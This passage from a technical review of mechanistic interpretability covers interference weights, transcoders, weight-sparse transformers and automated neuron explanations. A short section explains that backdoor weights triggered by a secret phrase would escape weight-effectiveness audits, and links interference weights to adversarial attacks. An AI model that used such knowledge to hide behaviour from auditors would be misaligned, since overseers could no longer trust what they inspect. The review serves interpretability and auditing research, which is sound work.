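| Newline in ordinary prose | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | No |

The unit is a newline detector mainly because its weights suppress other whitespace. Sorting the weights by effectiveness shows this by moving the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight to the top.

Turner and colleagues scored weights like these by recalculating the unit's activation without each weight. A simpler method multiplies the weight by the source's activation whenever the target fires. It would not count the effect of a weight that stops the target from firing, because the target then has no activation.

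*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes another transcoder unit whose input weights were misleading. The tokens that should have activated it, judging by those weights, did not do so when the researchers ran them through the model. However, many of the strongest connections between units in the study corresponded to meaningful steps in the computation.

### How much of the model can go

If interference weights were the only obstacle to reading this model, removing them should leave few enough weights to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text held out from training. The full model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats.

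| Share removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1 percent less probability, on a geometric average, and an increase of 0.070 means about 7 percent less. Removing the smallest weights first works far worse at every level. The 50 million weights left after the last step are still 17 times as many as the original model's parameters. Keeping only 1 percent of the weights would bring the number close to the original, but it badly damages the model.

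A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, about 40 percent were harmful and the rest had no effect. Even counting only the weights that are clearly helpful after allowing for statistical uncertainty, there are still tens of millions.

Most of the benefit comes from far fewer weights, however. In the sample, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones. The most helpful 2.4 percent of the weights provided 90 percent of the benefit, and the most helpful 13.6 percent provided 99 percent. In the whole model, 2.4 percent would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Turner and colleagues point out that that many weights might be acceptable if each remaining one were easy to understand.

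These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, which can mislead when one weight's effect depends on another. Suppose two features always occur together, and one adds 1 to a logit while the other subtracts 1. Removing either weight alone changes the prediction and may increase the loss, so both seem helpful, even though removing both would change nothing. The newline unit's position weights could behave like this, since their two contributions nearly cancel. The sample may therefore overstate how many weights the model needs.

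Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described in terms of these tokens and transcoder units. They suspect that a different set of units would help more than a better way to rank the weights. For example, suppose 2,000 tokens end words and 2,000 others begin them. Expressing the rule that a word ending makes a word beginning more likely takes four million weights between individual tokens, but only one between the two groups. The transcoder could also be improved, since some of its units are polysemantic.

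Another approach splits the weight matrices into separate mechanisms. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has tested it on a network where the interference is already known. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the resulting parts. Olah and colleagues also doubt that a small network's weights are always a sum of separate mechanisms. If two features that must both be doubled share one dimension in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 doubles both, and it would be odd to divide that weight between them.

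### ERA and TWERA in larger models

The one-layer model is small enough for these measurements, but current language models are too large. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 10 million units on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Thirty million units form about 450 trillion pairs, too many to test one by one.

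One example is a unit in the research model that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights connect it to units not clearly related to games. One likely reason is that the two units in a pair may never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect, however large its weight.

Ameisen and colleagues checked whether connected units are ever active together, for 1,000 units on about 150 million tokens. In many of the groups with the smallest weights, fewer than 10 percent of pairs were ever active together. Even among pairs with the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion were never active together. A strongly negative weight can be useful because it keeps two units from being active together, but this doesn't explain the pairs with positive weights. A larger sample of text might still reveal cases where these connections matter.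 Turner and colleagues cite this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Ameisen and colleagues drew their conclusion about the 18-layer model.

To correct for unused connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often its two ends are active together. With a_s for the source's activation and a_t for the target's, one correction is expected residual attribution:

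ERA = V × E[a_s, counted only where a_t > 0]

The other, target-weighted expected residual attribution, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Suppose a source has an activation of 2 on 1 percent of tokens and is inactive on the rest, and each of its targets has an activation of 1 when it fires.

| When the target fires | V | ERA | TWERA |
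|---|---|---|---|
| On 1% of tokens, never with the source | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly when the source does | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| On every token | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| On 1% of tokens, but the weight stops it whenever the source is active | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the large unused weight in the first row. TWERA also ranks the target that depends closely on the source above the one that is always active. But both give zero to the last connection, even though it has a strong effect. The same problem would have occurred with the whitespace weights of the newline unit.

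When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game unit's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The new list kept the clearest entries from the old one, such as a unit for ultimate frisbee, and dropped many unrelated ones. However, some connections with tiny virtual weights also ranked highly, so the ranking depended heavily on which units were active together. Units related to games tend to be active in the same texts, whatever the weights between them, so a sensible list is weaker evidence about the weights than it appears to be. A list sorted by TWERA is also no longer a reading from the weights alone.

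They had more success when they limited the analysis to a narrow subject. They gave Haiku 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only units that were active on at least ten problems. Most of the remaining connections then made sense, linking units for particular numbers to units for parts of the answer. This works because the chosen units have many chances to be active together, but it requires knowing the subject in advance.

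Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka Attribution*, 2026) tested ERA and TWERA on the harder toy network, where the real connections are known. They could reproduce the network's behaviour reliably only by keeping the compressing matrix fixed during training. They compared the two corrections with a method that learns to rank all the weights by repeatedly suppressing many at once and measuring the loss. The learned ranking identified the real weights far better than size, ERA or TWERA did. Using it to leave out some of the weights could also reduce the loss below that of the intact network, which is good evidence that interference weights can do harm together as well as individually.

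### Can alignment research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least pay them much less attention than real ones. They regard interference as essentially noise, which would largely disappear if someone expanded the network to its full size and kept training it. If so, any harmful behaviour that a model learns in training should depend mainly on the real weights. But they say they are not fully convinced, and that whether anyone can understand a whole model from its weights may depend on whether interference can be ignored.

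The main reason for doubt is adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Interference weights could make such attacks possible. In the copying network, these weights are typically about 0.2 in size. If all 99 weights leading to one output from other features were that size, an attacker could change each of those features by 0.05, up or down as needed, and shift the output's sum by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1, as much as if the missing feature were fully present. On ordinary inputs, few features are present at once, and the bias removes most of the interference.

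Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that also had 100 features and 20 dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice as much interference as the robust one.

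Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network to test whether this changes its robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues provide more evidence from small networks. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between classes, and a standard search method found very similar attacks, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar overlaps. An attack designed for one network worked on another 5 percent of the time when features were independent, and 98 percent of the time when they were most strongly correlated. They conclude that superposition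 is enough to make a network vulnerable, though networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

An interference weight that has almost no effect on ordinary text could therefore matter on an input designed to exploit it. The effectiveness scores for the one-layer model are averages over its training text, so they don't rule this out. The "utions" weight has little effect because other paths keep "utions" unlikely after "IN", but they might not do so on an unusual input.

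The scores could also miss a backdoor. If a backdoor's weights act only after a secret phrase, they score zero for both effectiveness and helpfulness on text without that phrase, just like unused interference weights. An auditor who filtered out the backdoor's weights would remove it from the description of the model but leave it in the model.

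## Units and networks built to be readable from their weights

When an ordinary network's weights are hard to read, researchers have replaced the MLP layers of the trained model with transcoders, or trained whole new networks in which nearly every weight is zero. Both approaches give weights that are easier to read, but these are not the weights of the ordinary network that most researchers want to understand.

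### Splitting an attribution in two

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Transcoder units have input and output weights like those of ReLU neurons, and training penalises their total activation. In one Pythia transcoder, about 44 of 32,768 units were active on a typical token.

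An earlier unit i contributes this amount to the sum inside a later unit j at the same token:

a_i × (w_out,i · w_in,j)

The activation a_i depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight and is the same for every text.

Sparse autoencoders don't allow this split. Thousands of neurons lie between a feature before an MLP layer and a feature after it, and their responses depend on the input, so a researcher has to measure the connection again for each text. Suppose a measurement on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames excites a later feature. English surnames might excite it too, and Polish surnames might not excite it in other sentences. With transcoders, a dot product for each kind of surname shows how strongly it pushes the later feature, whatever the sentence.

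The split takes as given how much an attention head attends to the earlier token, although any contribution that passes through the head also depends on that amount. It also treats normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which the researchers estimate from data.

To name units in the first layer, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied each unit's input vector by the token embeddings. The top tokens for one unit were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers describe these as parts of European surnames, primarily Polish ones, although "chenko" is a Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkish one.

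### Blind case studies

Someone who has already seen the texts that activate a unit tends to look for connections that fit them. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine random units from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one does without seeing any text. They could use any of the weights, and they could run the model on passages they couldn't see, check which units were active and calculate how much each contributed. In seven of the nine studies, they also ruled out looking at which first-layer units were active, because these usually correspond to single tokens and would nearly reveal the text.

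One success was unit 355, which they studied without the extra rule. They began with a passage that activated it strongly. At the current token, the largest contributions came from first-layer units whose top tokens were all semicolons. Earlier tokens contributed through units for an opening parenthesis, surnames and years such as 1973. A second passage showed a similar pattern, with a further contribution from a unit for words like "Accessed" and "Springer". They guessed that unit 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text, the first passage contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also fitted the guess.

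Dunefsky and colleagues failed to interpret unit 479 correctly. Many earlier tokens contributed to its activation, and in several passages whose text was hidden from the researchers, the weights led back to "estimated", "total", "with" and "a". They guessed that the unit fires on phrases like "with a total estimated". Many of the strongest examples matched, but many of the weaker ones were quite different. The researchers had chosen their passages from the few that activated the unit most, so the guess had the usual bias of top-activating examples even though nobody had read the passages.

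Overall, they counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures. One success was a guess that a unit was largely uninterpretable. In the other failure, they guessed that a unit fires on biology as a field of study, but it also fires on chemistry, psychology and economics.

The names in all nine guesses came from the weights, but activations on hidden passages determined which of the many connections to follow, much as ERA uses activity to filter virtual weights in larger models. None of the guesses is therefore strictly a weight reading. The studies show that weights can contribute a great deal to a correct description, but not how well someone could do with the weights alone.

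A unit that fires on "caught" showed a different problem. Dunefsky and colleagues ran short prompts through the original model, then again with transcoders replacing all the earlier MLP layers. They did the same for the citation unit, using prompts with and without the comma that often precedes the year.

| Prompt | Activation with the original MLP layers | Activation with transcoders |
|---|---|---|
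| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |

In the original model, the "caught" unit responds about 25 times as strongly to the participle as to the active verb. With transcoders, the ratio is less than two, so a reader who followed the transcoder weights perfectly would conclude that the unit fires on both. For the citation unit, the reading is correct, and the comma makes as little difference as predicted from the weights. However, the transcoders account for well under half of that unit's activation.

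### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can also match a layer's outputs by computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where this is easy to see. The original layer takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When the training inputs were random and sparse, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made a single input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, account for 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit, absent from the original layer, that fires on that input and outputs the same vector.

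The new unit exists because of the sparsity penalty. The original method needs three active units to process the repeated input, and the new one needs only one. For example, the transcoder could use

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

with an output vector of (1, 1, 1), and keep its other units inactive on this input. If all three entries are 1, the activation is 1 and the output is correct. But if x₂ falls to 0.9, the original layer gives (1, 0.9, 1), while this unit gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

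"Detects this pattern and reproduces it" is a correct reading of the transcoder's weights, but the layer doesn't do this. Measuring the transcoder's error on the repeated input wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error there is zero. Real training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. A transcoder unit that reproduces the layer's output for such a passage isn't always a mistake, since the language model may have memorised the passage too.

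To fix this, Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's. Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, whereas near the repeated input each of the transcoder's three outputs depends on all three inputs. Penalising this difference during training removed the extra unit, although the units for the three entries remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the model's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably affects that Jacobian.

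An ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it replaces one layer and has to reproduce that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind Ameisen and colleagues used, a unit can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small Boolean network with known logic in which such a transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. The transcoder's behaviour matches the network's, but its weights no longer show the intermediate steps. In a discussion of this result, one reader suggested trying inputs other than 0 and 1, where the two computations should give different answers.

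For an ordinary model, a transcoder's weights can suggest what the model does, but only a test on the model can confirm it, as the two "caught" prompts did. Reading the neurons directly avoids this problem. However, Dunefsky and colleagues found that a handful of transcoder units accounted for most of one GPT-2 layer's contribution when the model completed "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", and that many more neurons were needed to do as well. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons can be as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, which weakens the general case for reading a substitute instead of the neurons.

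### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the network itself easier to read by training it to use few weights. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four is nonzero at the places where layers read, write and compute.

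Sparse weights make individual entries of the residual stream meaningful. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so sparsity encourages the model to keep a concept in one or a few entries, which a reader can name separately.

To find the part of a model that performs a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. They then:

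1. Attached an on-off switch to every neuron, every attention channel, and every place where a layer reads or writes an entry of the stream.
2. Froze anything switched off at its average activation over the training text.
3. Trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts switched on as possible.

They usually stopped at a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent for the correct answer.

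### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit for this task has two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head:

- Neuron 985 is positive on both kinds of opening quote. As a logical relation, it is "single or double".
- Neuron 460 is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
- The head uses neuron 985 to find the opening quote and copies the value of neuron 460 from there to the current token. A positive value favours a closing double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

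The circuit uses nine weights. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect them all. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to understand this circuit without any data from the task. They also checked the circuit's parts on the full training text, where only some kept exactly the same meaning.

One simplification was to treat the signal the current token uses to search for the quote as a constant. Across all training text, this raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting the signal to zero raised it by 0.000147. So most of the signal's contribution to lowering the loss comes from its constant part.

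### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold to detect nesting. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no more open brackets, the average drops to 0.1, and we would expect the model to wrongly close it with one.

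Gao and colleagues found this mistake in the complete model, and produced the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. These are unusually good tests because the reading predicted specific failures on inputs unlike those the researchers had used to find the circuit. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets in a related way.

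But this circuit would be hard to find from the weights alone. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Two ablations tested the circuit for each of the 20 tasks. The model still performed the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average, but did much worse when only the circuit was removed. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

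Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing activations at their average is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on real text. It would also swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. In early experiments, even the first part of this test was much harder for the circuits to pass.

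Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

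### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori doubted that they showed what the models were doing, partly because earlier work had found that a network with random weights can perform well on vision tasks when parts of it are switched off.

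One check used a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed only about 10 nodes, which is mildly reassuring. But because pruning can also find a small circuit for a nonsense task, finding one is weak evidence that the model already had a mechanism for the task.

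Some nodes also changed their meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the original model. This can happen without any change to the node's own weights, because pruning removes other inputs to its sum. Here is one arrangement that would produce the change:

| Token | Input that pruning keeps | Input that pruning removes | Total in the original model | Total in the circuit |
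|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male name | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female name | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Negative on female names" correctly describes the connection that remains, but it is wrong about the node in the original model because it leaves out a term.

A circuit can also omit a step that the model relies on. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In a pruned circuit for pronouns, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit works only because the remaining value signals are near zero everywhere except on names.

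The most serious result is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", each with one male and one female name. Two rules for choosing the pronoun fit these sentences equally well, "match the gender of the first name" and "choose the opposite gender to the second name". When both names have the same gender, only the first rule is correct. The original model answered correctly on 81 percent of such sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning procedure 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule and almost never gave the right pronoun when both names had the same gender.

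Normalisation explains part of the problem. If many nodes each add a little support for the right answer, pruning can keep only a few of them, and normalisation then magnifies their contribution. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. Their performance on the new sentences improved in one model but worsened in another.

Drori's circuits differ from those that Gao and colleagues published. In particular, Drori set removed activations to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Drori concludes that the pruning procedure is flawed, and that the results are weak evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The successful bracket attacks support this distinction between pruning and training, since they worked on the complete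 model.

### Replies and a stricter test

One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that using zeros had given smaller circuits, having generally seen the opposite. The same commenter found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear. Another had seen similar problems and blamed them on removing all the unwanted parts at once. If two parts cancel each other, as the newline unit's position weights nearly do, removing both changes little, so both seem irrelevant.

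In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use a stricter test in VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting weights into subcomponents. The model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents is partly or wholly removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an optimiser searches for the ones that change the output most. In the post announcing the method, they say their experience with this test casts some doubt on the circuits most other methods find.

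### Testing single weights on new text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights in the complete models rather than in pruned circuits, using the whole range of training text. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs describing those places. If a description is good, keeping the weight only where the description applies should prevent most of the damage from removing it, and keeping it only where the description doesn't apply should prevent very little.

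For example, suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only in the described places reduces the increase to 0.002, the description recovers 80 percent of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places leaves an increase of 0.009, those places recover 10 percent. The score is the smaller of 80 percent and 90 percent (100 − 10), so it is 80 percent. The passing score is 75 percent, and a description can't apply to more than half of all token positions.

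| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two sparse models are the ones from Gao and colleagues and from Drori. About a quarter of the sparse models' more influential weights passed the strictest test, while in the dense models nearly all the descriptions that seemed to work at first failed it. Sparse training does seem to make weights easier to describe, even if the pruning procedure is unreliable.

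These descriptions come from ablating weights rather than reading them, and they cover when a weight matters but not what it does. They still show a limit on how much of these sparse models anyone can currently explain one weight at a time. About 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the better model have no short description that holds up, though some of those weights have too little effect for the test to measure.

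### Back to dense models

A clear circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary model has the same one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. For a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its single-quote value and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment with the choice between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. These results show that researchers can use signals identified in the sparse model to change the dense model's behaviour. But training had pushed the two models to match, and the experiments don't show that the dense model contains a nine-weight circuit for quotes.

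Removing weights from a network after training may not help either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studies versions of a vision transformer with 70 or 90 percent of their weights removed. The pruned models' weights were more modular, but among circuits that reproduced their model's behaviour equally well, those in four pruned models used slightly more of the nodes than the original's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. With a different ablation method, one model with 90 percent of its weights removed showed no clear difference in circuit size. Gao and colleagues removed far more weights and let the network adapt as they did so.

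## Neurons of Qwen models described in words and then tested

A description of a neuron can come from its weights, from the texts that activate it, or from both. Researchers can test any such description by using it to predict the neuron's behaviour and then running the model. For years most of these predictions were poor, but in November 2026 Tigges and colleagues reported much better ones for the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba.

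### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the describing and the testing. For each neuron in the largest version of GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 read passages that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation on every token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages.
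3. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

Of 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. Cammarata, who started the project, now says about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

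A correlation is high when the guesses rise and fall with the activations, even if the guesses are the wrong size. Guesses of 0, 1 and 5 correlate perfectly with activations of 0, 2 and 10. The explanations also leave out what the neuron is for. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, but the explanation would be the same in either case. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very badly on unfamiliar text, because they only describe a correlation between the text and the neuron's activation.

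### Testing for "all and only"

About 1,700 of the explanations (about one in 180) had scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these, treating each as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence. The team also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered it.

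The neurons fired on 64 percent of the examples that matched their explanations, but only 50 percent of the text on which they fired matched those explanations. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, explained as four-digit years, fired on 1959, missed 2003 and fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did no better, but all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

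Huang and colleagues explain how an explanation can score so well and still be wrong. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so they fit. The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of this is

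1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent

and the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. When GPT-3.5 writes examples from the explanation itself, about half of them contain "2001", and the error is obvious.

The 50 percent figure is strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero, however small, whereas Bills and colleagues tried to explain only the strongest activations.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their explanations imply. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If some neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing the neurons in each layer whose explanations most confidently mentioned the concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer no more often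 than swapping randomly chosen ones. The neurons for numbers did somewhat better.

The swaps succeeded far more often when the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test prompts. In the first layer, the best 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So the network did contain suitable neurons, but the explanations had failed to identify them. However, no single neuron changed the answer on any task, so a correct explanation of one neuron could also fail this test.

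Some of the trouble comes from writing the explanations in English. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say which words are "related to the prefix 'an'". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better.

### A better search for descriptions

Choi and colleagues kept the basic design in 2024 but generated 25 candidate descriptions for each set of strong activations and used a finetuned model to choose the best. The extra candidates help because their scores can differ widely. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a candidate about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one listing the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and a few others scored 0.86. The neuron responds to letters that the word "stability" happens to contain.

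They also described the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, since gated neurons have both. One neuron's strongest positive activations occur in passages that mention the East Coast or the eastern Sierra, and its most negative ones in passages about the Pacific Northwest. The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by a person.

The scoring passages for each neuron were the 20 that activated it most strongly and five random ones, so descriptions that are too broad could still score well, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave. Choi and colleagues also note that some of the neurons that mattered most to a particular answer had activations well below their strongest, and the descriptions might not apply to text that activates the neurons at those lower levels.

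### Subcircuits and modes

Tigges and colleagues start with a neuron's connections rather than its topics. For a given firing, they trace a subcircuit of the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later neurons that its output affected. They then group the neuron's subcircuits into clusters called modes. Firings in the same mode have similar causes and effects, even if the texts look unrelated.

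This tracing combines weights, which fix how strongly two neurons are connected, with activations, which show whether the text makes the earlier neuron active.

One example is a neuron that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for Tornado. The link could be the shared ending or the fact that Colorado has tornadoes, among other explanations. Subcircuits could help to show which is right. If earlier neurons that detect the ending "ado" drove both kinds of firing, the link would be spelling. If neurons for places drove one and neurons for storms drove the other, the neuron would have two separate functions. This would be better evidence than a chain of associations that someone thinks up after seeing the texts. Recursive generalization was a weak account of the vision neurons because it relied on such chains.

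Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect on the model. The rest have a few, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Measuring modes by their effect makes sense for understanding a neuron's typical firing, but it would be less useful for finding out why a model mentioned Colorado in a story about a storm. If the Tornado mode made up one in 200 of the neuron's firings, it would barely affect the totals, even though it fully explained the mention of Colorado.

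A clustering method will find clusters in almost anything, and in BERT, random directions produced themes as often as the supposed neurons did. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as a baseline. A random direction in a layer mixes the activations of many neurons. If it mixed 100 neurons with one mode each, it could have up to 100 modes, so the method should find far fewer modes in real neurons. If it found equally few in random directions, the small number found for neurons would be an artifact of the method.

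### Detection

AI agents wrote the descriptions in this study after running experiments on the neurons. In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire on that passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

However, random text is an easy alternative. Suppose a neuron fires on Colorado in 98 percent of its activating passages and on tornadoes in the other 2 percent. Suppose also that half of the test passages activate it, and that 3 percent of random passages mention another American state.

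| Description | Activating passages judged correctly | Random passages judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorado or tornadoes" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Colorado" | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| "American states" | 98% | 97% | 97.5% |

All three would score above 95 percent, including one that omits a mode and one that is wrong about 49 states. Telling them apart would require passages about Utah and passages about storms. The accuracy also depends on the mix of passages. If the neuron fires in 1 percent of ordinary passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, about 84 percent of the passages the judge flags will be false alarms.

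The 95 percent is therefore not comparable with the results of Huang and colleagues, who tested cases that each explanation specifically covered. They also used explanations written by a much older model. The new descriptions might well do better on the older test, but the detection figure alone can't show that.

### Simulation

The simulation test is harder because it requires the size of the activation on each token. A model guesses these activations from the description, and the guesses replace the neuron's real activations inside Qwen. If the guesses are good, Qwen should predict text nearly as well as before. This test avoids the problem with correlation, since guesses half the right size would add only half the right vector to the residual stream.

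In a test on strong activations, Tigges and colleagues reversed 73 percent of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The percentage is relative to the most damage that anyone could reverse. For instance, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and guesses could reverse at most 0.008 of that, reversing 73 percent of the 0.008 would lower the loss by about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the original damage.

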